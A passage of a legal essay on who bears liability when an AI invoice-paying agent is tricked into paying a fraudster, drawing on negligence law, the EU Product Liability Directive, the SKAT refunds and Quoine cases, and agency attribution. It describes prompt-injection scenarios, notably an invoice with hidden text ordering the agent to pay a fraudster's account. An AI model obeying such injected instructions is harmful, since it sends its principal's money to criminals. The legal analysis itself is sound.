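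The Taskforce also suggests that a developer which issues updates to reduce a risk is more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This could matter a great deal for prompt injection, since makers keep changing their defences as attackers get around them. A&O Shearman warn that developers might stop updating their products to avoid liability. They doubt that many would, because a court could find a duty anyway, and the missing updates would then be evidence of carelessness.

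A larger obstacle to recovering the £900 is that English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury or property damage. The claimant normally has to show that the defendant took responsibility for protecting them from that kind of loss, as a financial adviser might. American courts apply similar limits. The bookkeeper probably took on that responsibility towards its client, but a model maker that has never dealt with the business probably did not.

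The business would also have to prove that better design would have prevented the payment. As with Seymour's test in *Renault*, one successful rerun would prove little. A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce thinks courts could use simulations comparing different safeguards, and could draw conclusions against a defendant that failed to keep records. The case might therefore depend on the agent's logs, which the maker often controls.

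### The fraudster's own choice

Makers and deployers can reply that it was the fraudster who chose to steal. English law sometimes treats a later deliberate act as breaking the chain of causation between one person's carelessness and another's loss. The Taskforce gives the example of a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable for a stabbing even though it knows that criminals sometimes use knives. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes this example as somewhat extreme.

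Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for "the misuse of the AI by a bad actor". There are exceptions if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the developer or deployer could and should have prevented the misuse. But the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from AI "acting autonomously", unless that kind of act was unforeseeable.

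A tricked agent falls between these two cases. A bad actor caused the payment, but the agent made it on its own while working for the victim. A knife is a poor comparison, because a criminal uses the knife himself. If a stranger could make a kitchen knife attack its owner by posting a letter through the door, the owner would have a fair complaint against the manufacturer.

Older cases support that complaint when the theft was exactly what the defendant should have guarded against. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for about two hours to get wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole a diamond bracelet. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. The American *Restatement of Torts* contains a similar rule.

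A product that reads and pays strangers' invoices has to deal with fraudulent ones, so its maker can hardly treat fraud as extraordinary. But the decorator was liable because he had a contract with the householder and was looking after the house. A passer-by who noticed the unlocked door and walked on would have owed her nothing. The fraudster's choice to commit the fraud is therefore a weak defence for a bookkeeper or a company that sold the business its paying agent, and a better one for a model maker with a more distant connection to the business.

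Even then, a court could reduce the business's damages for contributory negligence if the business ignored the maker's warnings or did nothing when earlier payments went wrong. Pinsent Masons quote the Taskforce as saying that contributory negligence "is never a complete defence", so a court can divide the £900 between the maker and the business if both were careless.

### Several companies behind one agent

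The law of agency developed for people who took instructions from a principal and could be held responsible for what they did. An AI agent is the work of several companies. One trains the model, another turns it into a product and writes its standing instructions, and the deployer gives it access to an inbox and a bank account. Hardy complained that his compiler served two parties, and a commercial agent may serve more. When the agent follows a hidden instruction, the cause may be the model's training, the product's design, the access the deployer allowed, or all three.

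Kolt thinks agency law helps identify the problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion they should have and whether they are loyal to their users. He is more doubtful that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale. A clerk who could be dismissed for repeatedly falling for forged invoices has a reason to telephone the supplier, but a program has no wages to lose and no money to repay the £900. Kolt therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to govern AI agents.

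The UNCITRAL guide recognises that businesses now use systems that other companies designed and operate, and that they have little control over them. The Model Law still treats the user as the one who acted, but it does not affect any claim the user may have against the provider. This rule is sensible for the shop, which cannot be expected to investigate who built its customer's agent, but it leaves that investigation to the business using the agent.

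Claimants may find it difficult to identify the right defendant. APIL, the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, criticised the Taskforce's draft for understating how much harder AI will make this. It gave the example of a fridge that catches fire, whose wealthy manufacturer could spend heavily on blaming the AI system inside. The Taskforce's final statement offers claimants some help. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply the "material contribution" rule to AI. When several careless parties have each contributed to one loss, that rule can make a party liable without proof that its carelessness alone would have caused the loss. The claimant still has to show that each party was careless.

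### Contract terms

A business that bought its agent from a maker can rely on their contract, which avoids many of the problems with a negligence claim. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing responsibility for AI. But makers generally write those contracts, and software companies often promise little about their products and limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the past year. Under such a limit, a business that pays £20 a month could recover at most £240 of its £900 loss.

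English courts can strike down unreasonable limits on liability in a company's standard terms. But a small business would probably spend more than the £900 at stake finding out whether a limit was reasonable, so the limit may hold in practice even if a court would have rejected it. The business faces much the same problem with a claim against the fraudster, which would also cost more to pursue than it is worth.

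Companies that build agents on other companies' models can also be left with the loss. A&O Shearman calls them the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass liability to either their customers or the model maker. A term in the business's contract with the agent's maker does not affect the shop's claim, since the shop never agreed to it. The shop can still demand payment from the business, which must bear whatever it cannot recover from the maker.

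### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, overcomes several of these obstacles. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the Directive, manufacturers must pay for certain harm from defective products even without proof that they were careless. It counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, a limit the Law Commission is reviewing.

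A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can foreseeably use the product and any cybersecurity requirements that affect its safety. An agent that follows any instruction in any email would probably be defective, but one that is occasionally fooled by an excellent forgery might not be, because people are not entitled to expect perfection.

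Under article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals, which explain the Directive's purpose, give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The fraudster's act is therefore no defence once the claimant has proved that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court may still reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, for example by neglecting to install a security update.

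A claimant can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product, so a model maker may be liable alongside the company that built the agent. Courts can order defendants to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. Manufacturers cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract.

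But the business cannot recover its £900 under the Directive, because only human beings can claim. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. The recitals also exclude pure economic loss and breaches of privacy, so a private individual whose agent sent €900 to a fraudster, or passed on her medical records, would have no claim under the Directive for that alone. If the same hidden instruction had made the agent delete her family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them.

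Victims of financial loss must therefore rely on contract or national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

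## Was the system deceived or only exploited?

A fraudster can get money out of an automated system by giving it false information that its owner built it to rely on, or by discovering that it pays no matter what he tells it. The loss is the same, but deceit requires a lie that made a difference. A business suing over its £900 will therefore argue that its agent was deceived, and the fraudster will argue that it was badly made. In October 2025 the English High Court had to choose between these arguments in a case about £1.4 billion of Danish tax refunds.

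### The Danish refunds

Danish companies had to withhold 27% of their dividends as tax. Some foreign shareholders, such as American pension funds, were exempt under tax treaties and could ask the Danish tax authority, then known as SKAT, for a refund. Between mid-2012 and mid-2015, SKAT paid 4,170 refund claims based on share trading devised by Sanjay Shah, a financier in London, and others. The traders agreed to buy shares on or before the day a company declared its dividend, but settled the purchase only after the date that determined who would receive the dividend. None of the claims was valid under Danish tax law. SKAT sued in London for deceit and several related wrongs, all of which required proof that false statements had misled it.

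Someone acting for the supposed shareholder would send SKAT a form and a credit advice, a note from a financial firm recording a payment connected with a dividend. A clerk named Sven Nielsen checked that the figures agreed and that the claimant had evidence of the right tax status, then entered the claim for payment. By 2015 he was processing 70 or 80 claims a day. He had learned the job in the mid-1980s, and nobody had taught him what it meant to own a share under Danish tax law. Because a person checked the claims, Dechert is not quite right to call the system largely automated, but the judge, Andrew Baker, found Nielsen's work so mechanical that the case raised the same issue as an automated system would.

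SKAT argued that the papers falsely represented, among other things, that the claimants owned the shares for tax purposes and that the Danish companies had withheld tax from the payments they received. The High Court held that the forms and credit advices, taken together, made none of the representations SKAT alleged. Three of the four firms that filed the claims may have represented in their covering letters that tax had been withheld, but Nielsen ignored covering letters. Baker found that Nielsen would have paid even if a letter had described the payment the claimant received as compensation for a dividend.

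SKAT lost because the statements it complained of had not misled it. Baker called its controls "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent", but the court did not hold that careless victims lose. The Commercial Court's press summary, *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025), explains that a defendant cannot answer a fraud claim by arguing that the victim "should have spotted the fraud". Dechert comes close to saying that careless victims lose when it warns that the inadequacy of an automated system "will be fatal" to a claim. A guard who barely glances at a forged pass before letting a visitor in is careless, but the visitor has still deceived him. If the guard lets in everyone, with or without a pass, the forgery has made no difference.

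SKAT's files showed that it had depended little on such statements. In 2006 a French company, BT Opera, claimed a refund of more than half the tax on a dividend from the telecoms company TDC, although another company owned 88.2% of TDC. Officials discussed how traders might borrow shares around a dividend date to obtain refunds, and recognised that the usual papers would not reveal it. SKAT asked for more documents and eventually paid. It later simplified its form and stopped requiring the Danish company to certify that it had deducted tax. In 2012 one official told a colleague that he did not dare quantify the losses from unjustified refunds. By 2015 the disputed claims on Carlsberg's dividend came to 75% of all the tax due on it. Shah told German television in 2021 that the refund system was like "a big sign on the street saying, 'please help yourself'". Baker concluded that SKAT paid despite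 knowing that nobody was making the statements it later complained of.

### Reliance built into a system

SKAT's last argument was that its system had relied on the statements even if Nielsen had not. Baker accepted that the law allows for this, and called it systemic reliance. Suppose an online application has a box to confirm a fact, and a program rejects any application that leaves it blank. No person reads the form, but the program's designers expected applicants to vouch for that fact. Baker described the design as "anticipatory reliance", which becomes actual reliance each time the program accepts a ticked box. He agreed with the approach in *Renault v Fleetpro*, where a discount code served the same purpose as the box, and saw no reason to confine that approach to computers. A clerk who only checks for ticks completes the designers' reliance in the same way, even if the clerk misunderstands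 the form.

The designers' reason for requiring a ticked box matters. If a program rejects blank boxes only because they make it crash, a ticked box helps to cause the payment, but nobody has relied on what the tick means. Mondaq's *High Court dismisses claim by Danish tax authority* similarly distinguishes causation through system design from reliance through belief. Baker's reasoning makes this distinction less sharp, because a design can itself amount to reliance if its designers had the necessary belief.

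SKAT offered no evidence of what its designers had believed. It called no senior official who could explain the scheme, and Baker counted that against it. SKAT relied instead on a presumption that a false statement likely to produce a result did produce it. That presumption is very hard to rebut when the statement is fraudulent, but it is only an inference from the facts, and here the other evidence rebutted it.

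SKAT also argued that Nielsen would have rejected any claim if someone had told him the truth about it. Baker thought the right question was what Nielsen would have done if nobody had made the false statement. Almost anyone would stop paying on learning that a claim was bogus, even someone who had never considered what the claimant was representing. The judge in *Renault* had asked whether the computer would have acted differently with correct information, so that test and Baker's can give different answers about the same machine.

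Baker left open whether a victim of deceit must have been aware of the false statement, a question that Michelmores' *Conscious awareness in deceit after Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd v Ivanishvili* describes as long-standing and much debated. Later that year the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda and some other jurisdictions, held in a Bermudian case that awareness is unnecessary. Lord Leggatt's test for a claimant who acted on an assumption, quoted in Stewarts' *What impact will the recent Privy Council decision*, is whether the claimant "would naturally be expected to make" that assumption in response to the defendant's words or actions.

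This only partly helps an owner who never read the invoice. Long before the fraudster wrote anything, the owner had assumed that the agent would pay the right people. The owner still needs something like systemic reliance to connect that assumption to the fraudster's lie.

### The same refunds in other courts

SKAT has done better elsewhere. A federal jury in New York awarded it US$500 million against several parties involved in some of the same activities. A Danish court convicted Shah in December 2024 and sentenced him to 12 years in prison. Jyllands-Posten's *Shah fastholder uskyld i plyndring af Danmarks statskasse* (2026) reports that the court accepted the prosecution's argument that the documents SKAT received were based on fiction.

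Baker gave these decisions no weight. English law governed the claims before him, the claims and evidence abroad might have been different, and English courts treat another court's findings of fact as inadmissible opinion. The New York award therefore does not show that he was wrong about systemic reliance. The outcomes may differ partly because of how SKAT framed its English case. Baker thought its alleged representations looked like the work of lawyers, and noted that SKAT had not alleged the simplest one, that the claimant was entitled to a refund. A business that lost £900 in variant B or C could identify a false statement more easily, because somebody gave a false account number for a named supplier.

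The English decision may be overturned. *Denmark Has Until Dec. 12 To Appeal £1.4B Cum-Ex Defeat* (Dourou, 2025) reported that Baker had refused permission to appeal, but SKAT obtained it in January 2026. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Nyt i Sanjay Shah-sagen* (2026) gives the hearing dates as 9 to 16 March 2027. Shah's appeal against his Danish conviction opened in November 2026, and his lawyers are using the English judgment in it. According to B.T.'s *Sanjay Shahs forsvar har nyt kort på hånden i ankesag* (2026), they stress the finding that the contents of the refund applications did not lead SKAT to pay.

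### Two American cases on trading software

American prosecutors have brought wire fraud charges against people who exploited trading software. Wire fraud requires a lie, but the victim need not have relied on it. In two prominent cases, the judge found that prosecutors had not proved a lie.

Avraham Eisenberg borrowed from Mango Markets against tokens whose price he had driven up. The government argued that he misled the platform into lending against worthless assets, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*. Only the platform's software received the alleged misrepresentation. Judge Arun Subramanian ruled that the evidence did not support the jury's finding of false representations to Mango Markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). He set aside two other convictions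 because New York was the wrong place to try them.

Law firms explain the acquittal differently. WeirFoulds attributes it to the software being automated, which would suggest that nobody can make a false representation to such a program. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) stresses that a platform's functions can define the terms on which users deal with it. WilmerHale's explanation seems better, since Eisenberg did not misreport the market price. Prosecutors have appealed, complaining that the judge "ignored critical evidence" (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*).

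The other case concerned James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, brothers and MIT graduates who took about $25 million in 12 seconds from people running trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. The bots carried out sandwich attacks. When a bot detected that someone was about to buy a token, it bought first, which pushed up the price, and sold straight afterwards at that person's expense. The brothers set up bait trades that looked profitable to the bots, then used a software flaw to rearrange the transactions and left the bots' operators with nearly worthless tokens.

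Munene reports in *ETH MEV Fraud Trial Ends in Mistrial* that prosecutors called this a "bait-and-switch". On that theory, the brothers lied through the bait, by offering the bots, and through them their operators, what looked like ordinary trades but that the brothers never meant to complete. The indictment also alleged that the brothers sent an invalid digital signature to the software holding the bots' trades to make it release the details early.

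The jury could not agree in November 2025, and the brothers asked the judge, Jessica Clarke, to acquit them. DL News reports that James's lawyer compared him to Eisenberg, who had also made millions from a design flaw. Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), a Chinese account based on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that she found they had not lied in carrying out their plan. The wire fraud charges therefore failed, as did the linked money laundering charge. She did not decide whether they had behaved ethically or committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged.

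Her ruling is final because the Supreme Court held in *United States v Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a jury has deadlocked. Prosecutors can appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had convicted him, so a higher court could restore the verdict without a new trial.

### A system without fixed rules

Baker's ticked-box example involves a fixed condition, but nobody programs a language model to pay only if a particular fact is true. Dechert imagines a generative AI system whose inputs necessarily determine its outputs, a description that fits ordinary software better than a language model. A deployer instructs an agent in ordinary language, and how the agent applies those instructions to a particular invoice depends on the model's training.

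Some defendants in the SKAT case argued that systemic reliance could not apply because the alleged statements were unclear and needed a human mind to interpret them. Baker rejected that as a general rule, but said that if the person checking the documents forms a view of what they mean, and that view affects the decision, a court should consider that person's own reliance instead of the system's.

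An AI agent that compares an invoice with an order and decides whether the account number is plausible is more like that attentive checker than like Nielsen. Under Baker's reasoning, a court would then ask about the agent's own reliance, but the agent cannot sue and has lost nothing. The court would have to treat the agent's interpretation as the business's, or treat the owner's decision to delegate that interpretation as part of the system's design. The second option seems a fairly modest extension of Baker's reasoning. Owners presumably let agents use their judgement about invoices because most invoices contain statements that a sensible reader can act on.

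### Instructions, logs and reruns

The business would probably begin with the instructions it gave the agent. An instruction to pay invoices under £1,000 "to the supplier's account" suggests that the owner cared whose account it was. An instruction to pay every invoice under £1,000 doesn't show this, but the owner can still testify about why it seemed safe. In a small business, the owner may have designed the whole arrangement and so can give the evidence that SKAT lacked. A court would give more weight to emails from before the fraud than to what the owner remembers afterwards. If those emails show that the owner knew the agent paid any invoice it received and left it running, the business is in much the same position as SKAT.

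A log can show what the agent read, which tools it used and what text it produced before paying. It can prove that the false account number appeared in the fraudster's material and then in the payment order. It may also contain a passage of model output stating that the supplier's name and the amount match. That would help, but a model's written reasoning is not a dependable record of what produced its output. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is even weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible one for almost any payment. Nielsen likewise gave the court some plausible accounts of what he would have understood from the credit advices, but Baker thought he was mostly engaged in "a mental exercise he did not undertake at the time".

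Reruns come closest to the comparison Baker wanted. An expert gives the same model the same instructions and documents, without the false statement, and sees whether it still pays. Removing only the false statement is hard. If the lie is that the fraudster's account number belongs to the supplier, the expert should leave the number in place and remove whatever links it to the supplier, such as the name and letterhead. If the agent still pays, it did not depend on the lie. Deleting the number would not test this, because an agent can't pay without one.

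The expert would need to run the agent many times, both with and without the false statement. Suppose it pays the fraudster in 96 of 100 runs with the statement and in 40 of 100 without it. At least 56 of the 96 payments depended on the statement. If the actual payment was typical of those runs, the chance that the lie made the difference is at least 56/96, or about 58%. That is enough in an English civil court, where a claimant has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true.

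If the agent pays in 60 of 100 runs without the lie, the minimum falls to 36/96, or about 38%, and the reruns alone do not prove the point. Reruns alone prove it only if the agent pays less than half as often without the lie as with it. A business with weaker figures might still win because of the presumption in favour of victims of fraudulent statements.

The expert also needs the original model. Developers change and retire models, so by the time of a trial there may be nothing suitable to test unless someone has kept the version involved, its settings and the responses from its tools.

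### Testing the three invoices

Deception should be easiest to prove in Variant B, the fake directory. If the deployer connected the agent to a directory to find out which account belongs to a supplier, the case is close to Baker's example of the ticked box. The evidence of design is weaker if the agent found the directory by itself on the web, because the deployer never chose to depend on it. The log should show both the query and the false answer. In the reruns, the directory would return no result. If the agent then stops, or uses the account number on the supplier's genuine invoice, it was depending on the false answer in the original run.

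In variant C, the forged invoice, whether the business was deceived depends largely on what the agent checked. Suppose it matched the supplier's name and the amount to an order but never compared the account number with earlier invoices. That design is careless, but if the agent would not have paid without the supplier's name, the lie caused the payment and the business was deceived. An agent that pays any demand under £1,000 would have paid without the name, so the business would face SKAT's problem, made worse by Baker's view that a demand for payment does not by its nature represent that the money is due. A business with better checks can therefore have a stronger claim in deceit, even though the law does not punish carelessness as such.

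Without the hidden text in variant A, the agent would pay the supplier's real account. That proves the text caused the payment to the wrong account, but not that the agent relied on a false statement. Nobody designed the agent to act on orders concealed in invoices, so there was no anticipatory reliance on them. To test whether a false source mattered, the expert could keep the order but remove any words that make it look like a message from the owner, and see whether the payments mostly stop. The expert could also test whether the invoice's false sender mattered by sending the same document under the fraudster's own name.

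The Court of Appeal may clarify in March 2027 how much a claimant must prove about a system's design, but the case before it involves a clerk and a form. A court would probably need the deployer's instructions, a complete log and reruns on the original model to settle the issue for language models. It would also have to decide whether the agent's interpretation of an invoice counts as the business's own.

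## Whose knowledge counts when the agent is fooled?

When an employee learns something at work, the law often treats the employer as knowing it too, which lawyers call attribution or imputation. A business that has lost £900 may want to rely on attribution, because it seems to make the agent's mistake about an invoice the business's own. But if the agent came across a sign of fraud and paid anyway, the other side can use attribution to argue that the business knew.

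### The rule for human agents

Section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* sets out the American rule. In a dispute between a principal and an outsider, the principal has notice of any fact material to the agent's duties that the agent knows or has reason to know, even if the agent never passed it on.

*When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (DeMott, 2003) illustrates the rule with an art collector, Isabella, who sends her agent Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale, Bernard learns that someone holds an unrecorded lien on the land, a claim that secures a debt. He doesn't tell Isabella, but she still takes the land subject to the lien, as if she had known about it. In a second example, Bernard sells one of Isabella's paintings as a Vermeer although he knows it is a nineteenth-century forgery. Isabella believes it is genuine, but the buyer can sue her for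 fraud because Bernard's knowledge counts as hers.

A principal can have notice of text that only the agent had a chance to read. The American Law Institute (2018) describes *Dye v Tamko Building Products*, in which roofers ordered, opened and installed shingles for the homeowners who had hired them. The manufacturer had printed contract terms on the wrapping, including a promise to take disputes to arbitration. The federal appeals court in Atlanta held the homeowners to those terms.

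One traditional reason for the rule is that agents have a duty to tell their principals what they learn. DeMott thinks the traditional reasons are incomplete, and adds that agents may keep quiet about things they believe their principals would rather not know. Without attribution, Isabella would do best to hire people who never gave her bad news. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* makes the more general point that people who choose to act through agents should not escape the consequences of that choice. Both reasons apply quite well to software. An owner can tell an AI agent not to bother him with queries about small invoices, and if the agent's findings never counted against him, he could easily use that instruction to avoid knowing about problems.

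The rule does not cover facts that the agent has a duty to someone else to keep secret. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, describes it as covering what an agent learns in the course of the agency relationship. A language model's training text may have included a warning about the scam that later fools it. On Loewenstein's description, the business would not have notice of that warning, because the model was not working for the business when it was trained.

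A court would also have to extend the rule to software by analogy, since a program is not an agent in law.

### "I was deceived" and "you knew"

Section 5.03 concerns knowledge of facts. "This account belongs to the supplier" is false, so nobody can know it, and the section doesn't let the business treat the agent's mistaken belief as its own. To do that, the business still needs the separate rule on lies told to someone who acts for the claimant, which is difficult to apply to software.

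Section 5.03 applies naturally when the other side argues that the principal knew the truth, but the argument's effect depends on who makes it. In England, it gives a fraudster little help. Neither the staff's knowledge in *Renault v Fleetpro* nor the insurer's suspicions in *Zurich v Hayward* gave the liar a defence. American law is less generous to victims. DeMott notes that attribution can create a defence to a fraud claim, and American courts generally require reliance to be justifiable. Even so, reliance usually fails this test only if the victim knew that the statement was false or its falsity was obvious, so mere doubt would not normally be enough.

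Suppose instead that the business sues the maker for selling it a careless agent, and the maker replies that the business knew about the warning signs because the agent had registered them. It would be odd if this defence worked, since the knowledge existed only inside the maker's own product. An English court could reject it by relying on *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019). In that case, a company's sole shareholder, also a director, had taken about $204 million from its account with a broker. The company's liquidators sued the broker for paying out despite obvious signs of fraud, and the broker argued that the company knew everything the shareholder knew. The Supreme Court held that whether a person's knowledge is attributed to a company depends on the context and purpose of the attribution. The broker's duty existed to protect the company from this kind of fraud, and it would have been no use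 if the fraudster's knowledge counted as the company's. The trial judge had still reduced the damages by 25% for the company's own fault.

### An agent that obeys the fraudster

The best-known limit on attribution is the adverse-interest exception, which Loewenstein describes as covering knowledge that an agent acquires in conduct "entirely adverse" to the principal. If an accountant embezzles from his employer, for example, it would be absurd to say that the employer knows about it because the accountant does. New York's highest court reads the exception narrowly. In *Kirschner v KPMG* (2010), it confined the exception to agents who have totally abandoned their principal's interests, as when they loot the company.

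The hidden order in variant A causes that kind of loss. But section 5.04 of the Restatement also requires the agent to intend to act solely for its own purposes or someone else's. An agent that follows an injected instruction has not been bribed to change sides. If the instruction appears to come from the owner, the agent is like a loyal clerk who obeys a forged memo.

Agency law distinguishes carelessness from disloyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that under the duty of loyalty, everything an agent does for the principal must be for the principal's benefit. Agents also have a duty of care, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes from the Restatement as the "care, competence, and diligence" that agents in similar circumstances normally show. The clerk who obeys a forged memo may have been careless, but has not been disloyal. An AI agent that obeys a bare command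 from a stranger is harder to classify, because it may not have been mistaken about who gave the command. Its output served the fraudster from then on, but calling this an intention to serve him stretches the meaning of "intention".

If the exception does not apply, the business is in a strange position. Suppose the log shows that the agent read the supplier's real account number on the invoice but used the one in the hidden text. Because the agent was only fooled, section 5.03 seems to let the fraudster say that the business knew the right account all along. If the agent had betrayed the business, its knowledge of the real number would not count against the business.

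A court could avoid this by looking at the outsider's conduct rather than the agent's motives. Section 5.04 also has a rule that protects outsiders who dealt with the principal in good faith, but not those who knew the agent was acting against its principal. A fraudster who has taken over an agent should be in no better position than one who has bribed it. The same rule helps the honest shop that received an order for a £900 laptop. If the shop emailed a confirmation showing an unfamiliar delivery address and the agent read it, the shop can fairly say the business had notice, whatever had gone wrong inside the agent.

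### Quoine v B2C2

The leading decision on what a company knows when its software acts alone is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader keeping its market active, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders. He had first chosen a very high number, then 50.

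On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its pricing program, which stopped placing orders. No error message appeared because the alert was switched off. By 19 April so few orders were left that the exchange's software wrongly classified two customers who were trading with borrowed ether as unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, the customers' accounts paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, although one of the customers had only about 13.5 bitcoin. The price was roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

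At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine's terms said that a filled order was irreversible, but it cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. In Singapore a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows this. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side only ought to have known about the mistake but behaved unconscionably. But the programs had made the trades around midnight, when nobody at B2C2 was watching.

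The judges found for B2C2 on the contract by four to one. The majority emphasised that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The software could only do what Boonen had programmed it to do, so they examined his state of mind. They asked whether, when he wrote it, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also considered anything he learned after writing the program but before the trades, since a person who discovers a mistake and leaves the software running to exploit it is no better than one who planned to exploit it.

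Boonen had done neither. He chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 in abnormal conditions, and he thought trades at that price unlikely. To know of the customers' mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". His email did not matter because he wrote it after the trades. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of their contracts with B2C2.

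Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, objecting that the majority ignored the state of the market when the trades took place, which would normally be central to deciding whether someone knew of a mistake. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the surrounding circumstances, and Boonen's email showed what that was. Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades, since this would not have harmed B2C2 or anyone else, and B2C2 would otherwise keep a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. The majority thought such a test "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through software without a chance to review each deal.

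### When nobody programmed the decision

A court could ask Boonen why he typed the number 10, but nobody typed an instruction to accept the account number on a forged invoice. The maker's engineers trained a model for thousands of tasks, another company may have written the product's general instructions, and the owner told the agent to pay small bills. None of them thought about this supplier. The same model might also refuse the invoice on a second run, so a court cannot infer what somebody intended from what the model did. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

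Part of the majority's test would still work. It requires knowledge only of the type of mistake, and it covers the person running a program as well as the person who wrote it. If an owner discovers in May that his agent pays invoices with altered bank details, and leaves it running, he still has relevant knowledge in June. But most owners know only that invoice fraud exists. Counting that as knowledge would mean that every business knows about every forgery it receives, while not counting it would mean that a business using an agent knows nothing about any of its invoices, however suspicious they look. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, academics whom the majority quoted, raised a similar worry that a company using trading software would be immune, because if it never heard about its contracts, it could never know of the other side's mistakes.

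Mance's test avoids the problem because a court doesn't have to find a programmer and can instead ask what a reasonable person would have made of the material the agent read. But the test gives clear answers only in extreme cases. A price 250 times too high is almost certainly an error, while a message saying that a supplier has changed banks could be genuine, since suppliers sometimes do.

### Asking what the program knew

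Samir Chopra and Laurence White would attribute knowledge to the program itself. They proposed this in Chopra and White (2005), *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, and developed it in their 2011 book. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, explains the idea with a man in the street who is asked whether he knows the time. He says yes while reaching for his phone. He counts as knowing because he can easily get the information and use it. On this account, an artificial agent knows something if four conditions hold:

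- it is true;
- the agent has ready access to the information;
- the agent can use the information to do its job;
- the agent acquired the information through a reliable process.

We can therefore decide whether Amazon's website knows a customer's address without deciding whether the website has a mind. It knows the address if the address is correct, the site can retrieve it without an impossibly long search and use it to send books, and the code that saved it was reasonably free of bugs.

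Because of the first condition, this test, like section 5.03, cannot attribute a false belief about an invoice to the business. It mainly helps people who want to show that the business knew something, and it may make that too easy. Suppose last month's genuine invoice is still in the inbox. The agent can find it in seconds, so under this test it arguably knows the supplier's real account number even if it never looked. Few people would say a clerk knew the number if the invoice was in a filing cabinet the clerk had not opened.

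Other scholars resist the whole approach. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, argue against treating electronic agents as agents in law. Kolt says that how to establish what an AI agent "knows" or "should know" is still an open scientific question. Chopra and White can reply that their test depends on what an agent can do with information, which an expert can check from outside. But a language model may use a fact in one run and fail to use it in the next, so the expert may not get a clear answer.

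### Asking what people knew or should have known

A court could instead ask what the deployer should have known. The Restatement already treats a person as having notice of a fact that he should know to fulfil a duty to someone else. A bookkeeping firm that pays bills with its clients' money has such a duty, so it may have notice of warnings in its agent's logs even if nobody there opened them. The standard affects a business that pays its own bills less, because the deceiver cannot use the business's carelessness as a defence, and that carelessness would at most reduce the damages the business could recover from the agent's maker.

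In its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025), the Law Commission says that where a claim or an offence requires knowledge, the question is whether the relevant person actually had it, "not whether the AI system had the requisite knowledge". A company generally has the knowledge of the people whose state of mind the law attributes to it.

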